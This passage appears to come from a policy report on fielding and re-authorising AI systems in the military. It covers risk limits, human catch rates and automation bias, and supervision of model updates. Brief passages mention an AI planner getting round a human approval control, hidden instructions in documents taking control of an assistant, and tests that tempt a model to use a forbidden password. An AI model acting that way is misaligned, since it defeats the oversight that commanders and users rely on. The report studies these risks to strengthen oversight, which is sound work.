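| The change meets current regulations, unless the company explicitly asks for an exemption | The planner obeys the law and standing orders, or somebody requests a waiver in writing |
| It is consistent with defence in depth | Large orders still need a second signature |
| It keeps sufficient safety margins | Units still hold spare fuel in case a delivery fails |
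| Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the agency's safety goals | Serious errors rise by no more than an amount the commander set beforehand |
| The company monitors the effects | Staff count errors and know what count would make them withdraw the planner |

For the fourth principle, the guide gives numbers. The main measure is the yearly chance that a reactor's core suffers severe damage.

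| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the agency treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without needing a calculation of the plant's total risk, unless that total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the company can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

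The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. Suppose a plant has a total core-damage risk of 2 in 100,000 a year and wants to make a change that would add 3 in 1,000,000. That increase falls in the middle band, so officials can consider the request. If the change would add 2 in 100,000, they would normally refuse, however much money it saved the company.

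Unlike in the calculation above, a larger benefit does not raise the limit here. The benefit matters only in deciding whether a change that stays within the limit is worth making. Under Hegseth's rule, by contrast, a large enough benefit from speed could justify any amount of risk. A fixed limit protects against an official who exaggerates the benefit, which is easy to do with a new technology. But it may also forbid a change that would save far more lives than it endangered, and armies face such choices more often than power companies do.

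The guide's boundaries are approximate. Officials look harder at a request as it approaches one, and they consider uncertainty and the cumulative effect of earlier changes. The cumulative effect would matter a great deal if a model were updated monthly. If each update added 0.05 serious errors per 1,000 orders, nobody would object to any single update, but a year of them would add 0.6, more than half of the commander's limit.

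The numbers would not apply to a frontier model, because the staff cannot calculate a small change in risk for a system whose failures they cannot list. Applying the other four principles requires much less knowledge. A reviewer could ask today whether the second signature is still in place and whether the units hold spare fuel. The safety case for the old planner, which could barely meet the limit of one error per 1,000, would already have trouble meeting the third principle.

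### What haste and delay have cost

The F-35 fighter is a well-documented modern example of a weapon bought before its makers had finished testing it. The Pentagon ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun. Testing revealed more problems than officials had expected, because they had trusted computer models to catch most of them beforehand. In 2010, for instance, a structural part of the F-35B, the version for short take-offs and vertical landings, cracked after about 1,500 hours of a ground test that was supposed to last 16,000. Engineers then had to strengthen aircraft that were already built.

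In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the early start of F-35 production "acquisition malpractice". In March 2013 GAO put the cost of reworking aircraft from the first ten annual orders at about $1.7 billion. That is a small share of what the aircraft cost, and it leaves out the years when early jets could do little except train pilots. The Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024, when Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft. If the tests had revealed a flaw that nobody could repair, the Pentagon would have found it very hard to stop production.

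Supporters of rapid AI fielding can reasonably reply that replacing the model itself is much cheaper than rebuilding an aircraft. But the F-35 programme had another difficulty that also applies to software, which is that so many people depended on the aircraft before the tests ended.

The Mark 14 torpedo was a more harmful failure. American submarines went to war with it in December 1941, and Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975) describes its three faults. It ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic trigger often went off too early or not at all, and the pin in its contact trigger tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. The depth fault hid the contact trigger fault, because torpedoes that ran too deep rarely hit anything. Crews did not have a dependable weapon until the autumn of 1943.

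The Navy had fired only two live torpedoes in its 1926 trial of the magnetic trigger, and one failed to explode. It then fired no more live ones before the war, largely because each torpedo cost about $10,000 and the trigger was secret. A few more shots would have been well worth the money. When engineers dropped warheads onto steel plates in 1943, about seven in ten failed on a square hit. At that rate, two square hits would have had a 91% chance of producing at least one dud.

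The Navy skimped on these tests in peacetime, when it had plenty of time, so the Mark 14 is better evidence of the harm done by poor testing than of the harm done by hurry. It also shows that fielding a weapon first and repairing it later can fail if the office that designed it doesn't believe its users. Submarine captains reported the faults early, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, tended to blame the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net to prove that they ran too deep, and the bureau at first disputed even that result.

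Delay has also killed people. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose raised, V-shaped hulls deflect the blast of a buried bomb. South Africa had used such hulls since the 1970s. The Marine Corps chose to rely mainly on armoured Humvees, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not make the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority until May 2007. In the meantime, roadside bombs killed many American troops. In December 2008, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had known about the threat and the vehicles before the war began.

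The number of lives the mine-resistant vehicles would have saved is uncertain, though officials have credited them with saving thousands. Using military records, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013) that moving infantry from light vehicles to armoured ones saved lives at a reasonable cost, but that moving them again to mine-resistant ones made no appreciable difference to deaths. The study cannot completely rule out that commanders sent the best-protected vehicles to the most dangerous roads, which would hide some of the benefit. Even on Rohlfs and Sullivan's figures, delaying the first move to armour would have led to more deaths.

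Once Gates intervened, the programme moved very quickly without giving up testing. GAO's 2009 testimony attributes the speed to simple requirements, proven technology and orders from nine suppliers at once. Testers blew up sample vehicles while the factories were building more, and the Pentagon dropped designs that did badly. The hull's basic physics was well understood, so testers only had to find out which vehicles were well made. Testers of a frontier model with new abilities have no comparable understanding to start from.

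Officials spent little of the 27 months between the Marines' request and Gates's decision testing the vehicles, so the delay left troops less protected and produced almost no evidence. In the worked comparison, this delay corresponds to a test with a detection rate of zero, which is never worth waiting for. An AI authorisation can take two years, and some of that time is probably spent waiting for a signature while no testing takes place. The Barrier Removal Board could cut much of this waiting at little risk, provided its members first check whether anyone is using the time to test the system.

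## Whether operators can supervise a more capable system

The limits that make early fielding tolerable often include a human check, such as the officer's approval of the planner's fuel orders. Section 1535 raises the question of how well people will be able to override advanced AI, and Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but neither specifies what share of mistakes supervisors must catch. If approval to field a system relies on a human check, it depends on the share they actually catch, which can change whenever the model changes.

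### What a supervisor needs

To stop a bad order, an officer needs enough time, the right information, the skill to recognise the mistake, the authority to act and a control that works. A more capable planner strains all five:

| The officer needs | With the old planner | With a stronger planner |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five minutes for each order | Orders arrive faster than anyone can check them |
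| Information | The few reports behind each order | Each plan draws on thousands of reports |
| Skill | Officers planned by hand until recently | They get less practice, and the remaining mistakes are subtler |
| Authority | Nobody minds if an officer rejects an order | Overruling a planner with an excellent record takes some nerve |
| A working control | The order waits for a signature | The planner may already have sent the order, or found a way round the control |

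If each of these conditions holds for 95% of orders, independently of the others, the officer can stop a bad order only 77% of the time. Authority is easy to overlook because the regulations appear to settle it. An officer who has wrongly rejected three good orders this month may well sign the next doubtful one, even if the regulations allow a rejection.

### The joint error rate

What matters to the units waiting for fuel is how many errors get past both the planner and the officer:

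joint error rate = system's error rate × share of errors the operator misses

Suppose a headquarters issues 1,000 orders using its old planner, which gets 10% of them wrong, and officers catch 80% of those errors. Errors then take effect in 2% of orders (10% × 20%), or 20 orders. The new planner gets only 2% of orders wrong, but officers catch just 20% of its errors, so errors take effect in 1.6% of orders (2% × 80%). The planner's error rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the rate of errors that take effect has fallen by only one-fifth. If the headquarters then issues 3,000 orders because planning has become so easy, the number of bad orders that take effect rises from 20 to 48.

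These figures are illustrative, but there are good reasons to expect catch rates to fall. People get bored when errors are rare. Developers also tend to remove the obvious errors first. And *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper, points out that training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that survive are likely to be ones that people miss.

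The evidence that people miss a larger share of a system's errors as it becomes more reliable is stronger than the evidence for how large the effect is. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they always did worse than people working manually. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs, including some of different people whom commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches from a lenient security setting and 21% of those from a stricter setting, which produced about a hundredth as many false matches.

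On those figures, the stricter setting would still let about 40 times fewer false matches past both the software and the reviewer, a much better trade-off than in the planner example. But Edakoth and colleagues did not tell the volunteers what the software had decided, so the experiment measured how hard the errors were to see but not any tendency to defer to a machine. Real reviewers face both problems. The share of false matches that people missed also varied nearly twofold among four algorithms of similar accuracy. A headquarters choosing between two equally good planners should therefore find out which one makes mistakes that its officers can spot more easily.

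### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew, with trained crews at the controls both times. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base. The system had displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

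According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about, and some of the Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

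Commanders then kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The control worked as designed, but the officer either didn't know or had forgotten that switching to "ready" in automatic mode would allow a launcher to fire.

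*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of human factors in the Patriot missile system, quotes the general who requested the investigation complaining of "absolute trust in automation". The Army's board of inquiry thought the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army had not put this into operators' training. An Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), added that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to track everything else in the sky.

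The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq, where nine ballistic missile engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, although that was only about one shootdown per 20,000 flights. An operator could therefore have watched the system handle thousands of aircraft correctly and still have had good reason to doubt it when it reported a missile. The board recommended more operator oversight and control.

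Hawley warns against putting much of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them. Designers, trainers and commanders had made the important decisions years earlier. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests.

### Experiments on automation bias

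Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether that source was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

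People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more of both and fell to 16% among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave officers more suggestible than no course. But changing an answer is only an indirect measure of bias, because some of the advice was right.

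Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the civilians. The rates were about 8% and 18% when counting only trials in which the advice was wrong and adjusting for differences such as AI background. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between them.

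This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, and the two surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. They count 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet already agreed with it. They may therefore have counted cadets who were right from the start and kept the same answer as rejecting the advice.

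### Supervising language models and agents

A day's work by an AI agent is much harder to check than an aircraft silhouette. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes on purpose. They readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but when a fault passed the automatic checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. A bad supply plan would usually be this harder kind of fault to notice, because no error appears on the screen when a plan relies on a false report.

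Experts also miss many errors when they check AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors in three experiments. These figures are low partly because other agents caught many errors. The person was still useful for noticing results that made no physical sense, while the agents were better at tracing faults through code and logs.

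*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they work, because checking the finished output misses too much. Many organisations keep the work short enough to allow this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's to reach the same reliability target. A headquarters that compared only the accuracy scores could underestimate how many officers it needed to review the work.

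Most of these studies tested people with a single system, so they show that catch rates can be low, but not how far they fall with a stronger model.

### AI decision support in recent wars

Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets, and it has greatly reduced the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues describe how about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to press reports, American commanders in the 2026 war against Iran used Maven extensively to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days. The reports do not establish how carefully anyone checked the results.

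The Israeli military has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, but it is unclear how well people reviewed them. Early reports alleged that operators had only seconds to approve a target from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, and attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the main weakness was in the rules, and giving each operator more time would not have fixed it.

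Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, notes that even the data Gospel uses is unclear from public reporting. There appear to be no public figures on how often operators of any of these systems rejected a recommendation, or how often they were right to. Kreps proposes recording the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence for every AI-assisted recommendation. If forces also recorded the operator's decision and what investigators later learned about the target, they could begin to estimate a catch rate from real operations.

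### Remedies

The West Point results give some support for training, but the Patriot crews were trained too. Hawley criticises the Army for drilling them in routines when they needed practice with difficult and ambiguous cases. For the supply officers, such practice would mean planning some orders by hand every week and working through cases in which the planner gave a wrong answer with high confidence. This training would take them away from other work, which is one reason organisations cut it once a system seems reliable.

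Displaying the system's uncertainty takes fewer resources. Kreps suggests common confidence bands, so that forces might act at once on a high-confidence identification, require human review of a medium one and collect more information on a low one. This directs attention well if the confidence scores are accurate, but no human checks the errors the system makes with high confidence. Better displays can also mislead their users. The three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) included a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

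Planted errors measure vigilance directly. Airport security services have long inserted images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The headquarters could add one false order to every 100 and block it from taking effect if an officer approves it. Results take a while to become informative, since catching 16 of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. The *EduPanel* results suggest making the planted errors as subtle as the planner's real ones. If the planner makes two serious errors per 1,000 orders, planting ten more means that officers meet errors six times as often. This will probably make them more alert, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

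Limits on tempo address the shortage of time. At five minutes an order, three officers can check 36 orders an hour. If the planner proposes 60, the headquarters can hold back the other 24, add two officers or let some orders through unchecked, and it should decide which before a busy night. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the general point that even well-motivated supervisors have limited capacity. But a limit that suits fuel orders would be fatal against a large missile attack. Although Hawley criticises the Patriot, he accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation because people could not keep up.

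### When human approval makes results worse

An officer's review can also make decisions worse, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. Unaided people make mistakes, and they sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. Kreps writes that Aegis misidentified it, but adds that investigators found the system had performed as designed and the operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. On either account, having people in charge did not prevent the disaster.

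The joint error formula leaves out good orders that officers spoil. Including them gives a simple test. If every error does equal harm and officers correct whatever they catch, human approval improves results only when

system's error rate × catch rate > share of orders that are correct × share of those that officers spoil

The old planner gets 10% of its orders wrong and officers catch 80% of those errors, which prevents 80 bad orders in every 1,000. They could spoil almost 9% of the 900 good orders before their review did more harm than good. The new planner gets 2% wrong and officers catch 20% of those errors, which prevents only four bad orders in every 1,000. Their review would now do more harm than good if they spoiled more than about one good order in 245. That is a demanding standard. The volunteers in the face recognition study failed to accept a third of the true matches they saw,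 although Edakoth and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult ones.

Errors rarely do equal harm. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as spoiling a good order, officers can spoil about one good order in 25 before their review does more harm than good. This favours keeping human approval for large or irreversible orders and dropping it for small ones that are easy to correct, as long as the planner cannot split a large order into small ones to avoid review. This arrangement does not help an organisation whose AI is poor. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can leave people worse off than no aid.

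The staff can measure both rates in one exercise by mixing orders that contain planted errors with orders they know to be correct, and recording how the officers handle each one. They should also measure the error rate of officers who plan the same orders without the planner, because the headquarters would return to that rate if it withdrew the planner.

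## Keeping an approval valid when the model changes

The commander's approval applies to one version of the planner, with particular tools and permissions, used by officers whose rate of catching its errors the staff have measured. Any of these can change within weeks, and some of the changes don't require anyone's approval.

### Which changes reopen the decision

The quickest way to judge a change is to go back to the safety case and see which sub-claims and assumptions it affects. For the planner, the results might look like this:

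| What changes | Example | What the staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier substitutes a stronger one | Reopen the whole decision |
| Instructions | Staff tell the planner to keep more fuel near the front | Repeat the standard test, and reopen the decision if errors exceed the limit |
| Tools and permissions | The planner can now send messages to other units | Reopen the decision, because the planner can do new kinds of harm |
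| Data | Reports start to arrive from a new sensor | Repeat the test with the new reports |
| Users | A new group of officers takes over | Repeat the planted-error exercise |
| Enemy | Forged reports become common | Reopen the decision, because the case assumed that at most one report in 100 is false |

The last two changes are easy to miss because nobody installs anything. When the enemy starts forging reports, the planner is still the system the commander approved, but the grounds for approving it no longer hold. Nobody will know this unless someone is counting false reports.

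### Comparing two versions

The staff should first fix the model version so that the supplier cannot replace it unnoticed. They can record the model's dated identifier, if it has one, along with the instructions, tools and permissions, but they still have to take the supplier's word that the model is unchanged. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes rerunning the same test every night and looking for unexpected changes in the results, a cheap check that the consultancy first proposed for medical software in 2024.

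When an update does arrive, the staff run a standard set of requests through the old and new versions and compare the failures. Suppose the old planner gets 1% of orders wrong, counting minor errors, and the staff want to know if the new one gets 2% wrong. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real doubling. The number of trials needed for each version is roughly:

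n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials of each version. Rarer failures need many more:

| Rise to detect | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
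| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

The commander's limit of one serious error per 1,000 orders falls in the third row. A smaller test will often find "no significant difference" between the versions, which people tend to take as good news. With 300 trials of each version, the staff would miss a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2% more than four times in five.

Testers can sometimes manage with fewer requests by giving both versions the same ones and counting only those on which exactly one version fails. If a minor update fails wherever the old version failed, and on an extra 1% of requests, about 800 requests are enough. But a newly trained model may well fail on quite different requests, and if its failures are unrelated to the old model's, this method doesn't reduce the number needed.

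Each new model needs the open-ended tests as well as the fixed test set, because a fixed set is good at finding abilities the model has lost but nearly useless for finding ones it has gained. The open-ended tests include the break-in exercises and the one that gives the model an impossible deadline and a password it is forbidden to use.

### Monitoring, incident reports and rollback

Monitoring in use can catch changes that no test anticipated, but it is slower than people expect. Suppose the headquarters issues 3,000 orders a month and a serious error takes effect in one of every 1,000, so it expects three a month. The staff investigate whenever they count seven or more, which would happen by chance about once in 30 months. If the error rate doubles, this alarm has only a 39% chance of going off in the first month and 78% within three.

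Incident reports are much more useful if they include near misses. In the planner's safety case, officers stop three wrong orders for every one that takes effect. Counting both gives 12 a month, rising to 24 if the rate doubles. An alarm set at 19 would raise false alarms about as rarely and catch the doubling in the first month 87% of the time. The alarm fails if officers don't notice the new model's mistakes, because the count of near misses would then fall while the harm rose.

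The first year after authorisation deserves the closest attention. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States. Sixty of them were recalled, 182 times in total, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

Once an alarm goes off, the staff need a way to roll back to the last approved version, which must still exist. The duty officer should have authority to do this at night without finding the person who signed the approval.

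### Continuous authorisation to operate

An ordinary authorisation to operate is based on an assessment of a system's security at one moment. According to ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate Implementation Playbook* (2025), staff often have to freeze updates and even security patches while they collect the evidence, so that the paperwork stays accurate. The freeze can leave known vulnerabilities unpatched.

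Under continuous authorisation, set out in a memorandum by the Department of Defense (2022), officials approve how a team builds and monitors software, so updates made that way do not each need a new authorisation. The team must show that it understands and continuously monitors what happens inside its system, can defend against attacks as they happen, and uses an approved design for developing and releasing software. The authorising official and the service's security chief then take the request to the department's chief information security officer. By November 2025, FedTech's *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025) reported much progress but plenty still to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, blames persistent authorisation delays on legal authorities, competing incentives and governance as well as the process itself, so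 a better procedure alone may not remove them.

Continuous authorisation suits the planner's ordinary software well but suits the model much less. The Pentagon's criteria, as its chief AI office (CDAO) describes them, apply to a "software factory", meaning the team and tools that produce the code. A supplier's model is produced outside that factory, and its new version could pass every security scan and still send fuel to the wrong depot. The headquarters would still need the version comparison before its officers relied on the update.

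### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than most regulators in approving changes in advance. Normally, the maker of a medical device must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a law has let the agency approve an optional predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

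The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced the December 2024 edition in August 2025. Both editions call for a description of the changes, a method for making and checking them, and an assessment of their effects. The earlier edition, transcribed in Innolitics' *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains each step in detail.

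First, the maker lists a few specific changes that testers can verify. These might include retraining the model on data from new patients to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The maker also states how often it will release updates, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

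The maker then writes a protocol for each change, covering data, retraining, performance tests and the update itself. It sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. It compares each new version with the last one, and also with the original to catch a slow decline over many updates. If a change fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. It may retest only if it finds that the cause lies outside the plan.

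The maker then assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and the FDA reviews the whole plan along with the device. After approval, the maker checks whether the plan lists each update and whether staff followed the protocol. If so, the maker documents the change and goes ahead. Otherwise, the maker will probably need to submit a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan can lead to seizure or an injunction.

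FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, uses the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. The system's plan allows retraining to speed up detection if accuracy stays above a set level, so an update that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no application. Using a different dose of the system's imaging drug needs one because the plan doesn't cover dosing. Changes to a device's intended use always fall outside a plan, as do most changes to the conditions or patients it is for.

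Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors recognise the scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from lung scans, is an example of a plan in use. The first version used only the scan, and the second adds age, sex and a breathing measurement. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), its developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. They had to show that the new version was not worse by ten percentage points or more. This rule is better than accepting the update if no significant difference is found, because testing too few patients then counts against the update instead of in its favour.

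The second version found 44.6% of the patients with the disease and the first found 41.0%, a difference of three patients. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed the test, which allowed a fall of up to ten points. That margin was generous, since a ten-point fall would mean missing about a quarter of the cases the first version found. The program still uses the old model for the 29 patients without a breathing measurement, which is a sensible way to roll back the update for individual patients.

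Few makers have used these plans. According to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues found them in only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026). But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among 168 devices in 2024, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 22 in radiology in 2025. Those two counts total 50, more than the 43 reported for the whole period. Inconsistent FDA records may explain part of the conflict, since the radiology review found that the agency's database disagreed with its own device summaries in nine of 34 cases. The review also found no public account of how makers would monitor performance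 or what decline would trigger retraining. All these studies count plans or grade their documentation, so it remains unknown whether devices with plans harm patients less.

### A change nobody can list

A similar plan could work for small changes to the planner. It might allow retraining on recent fuel use four times a year, provided the new version passes the standard test and keeps the same permissions. The staff cannot plan for a replacement model in the same way, because they cannot describe in advance what the supplier's next model will do differently, and so cannot choose tests to match.

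Medical regulators face the same limit. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee them. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" unless the provider defined the change beforehand. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed this definition must be. A vague enough definition would therefore exempt almost any new model from reassessment.

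In an August 2026 discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, the FDA asked what should happen when another company changes the underlying model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that such a change can alter what a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. The device's maker remains responsible for evaluating the finished product, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). One option in the FDA's paper is to retest the changed device on the same list of abilities, possibly under a change control plan. The list is broad enough to include resistance to manipulation and the handling of tools, so retesting would catch more than an accuracy test, but it would still miss any ability not on the list.

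The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this trade and argues that monitoring finds failures no earlier study could predict. It does, but only after those failures have happened. The trade makes sense when errors are frequent and mild, but very little sense for a planner that could empty a theatre's fuel reserve with a single error. The discussion paper is not guidance, and comments closed on 19 October.

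An organisation can approve the procedure for assessing a new model in advance. The commander could agree now that any replacement starts again in the sandbox, with the open-ended tests and the planted-error exercise, and that the old planner stays in use until the replacement passes. This avoids weeks of argument about which tests to run, but the commander still has to decide at the end whether to approve the new model.

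### NSPM-11's clause on supplier changes

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches".

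The clause benefits the headquarters in two ways. The supplier could not withdraw the planner during a campaign, and the version in use would stay the one the commander approved. The second benefit gets less attention, but without it every test result in the safety case could go out of date unnoticed.

However, a contract cannot fully satisfy the wording, which covers what a company is able to do. A company that runs the model on its own servers can always switch it off, and a contract can only forbid it from doing so. To remove that ability, the government would need its own copy of the model on computers it controls. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but units would then lose the system the clause is meant to keep available. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

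NSPM-11 does not define "materially" and makes no exception for safety fixes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) leaves the word out, so a cautious supplier might ask permission for every change. The office assistant, for example, reads 20,000 documents a day, one in a million of which contains hidden instructions that take control of it. If approval of the supplier's complete fix takes ten working days, the chance of at least one takeover in the meantime is 18%. If approval takes six months, the chance is about 92%, and it would be higher once attackers learned of the weakness.

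A safety fix can also break things, so suppliers shouldn't be free to install any change they describe as one. A filter tightened against questions about explosives might start refusing to plan ammunition deliveries, which a commander would fairly describe as degrading the system. The FDA's plans suggest a compromise in which the contract lists a few kinds of urgent fix, such as blocking a known attack. The supplier could install these once they pass a short agreed test, with immediate notice and a rollback if orders start failing. Larger changes would wait for approval. Because advance approval still counts as approval, agencies could write this into contracts without changing the memorandum.

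### When the supplier retires the old model

Fixing the version works only while the supplier keeps running it. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January, 60 days later. Some cloud companies that resell the models set their own dates, and a military contract could set others. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it retires old models because keeping them available is costly and complex.

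Sixty calendar days contain only about 43 working days. If an officer needs ten minutes to judge each order, marking 2,300 trials of the new version would take about 48 working days, leaving no time for the break-in exercises, the planted errors or any parallel running. According to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has deprecated most models around a year after release. An authorisation that takes two years could therefore arrive after the model is no longer available.

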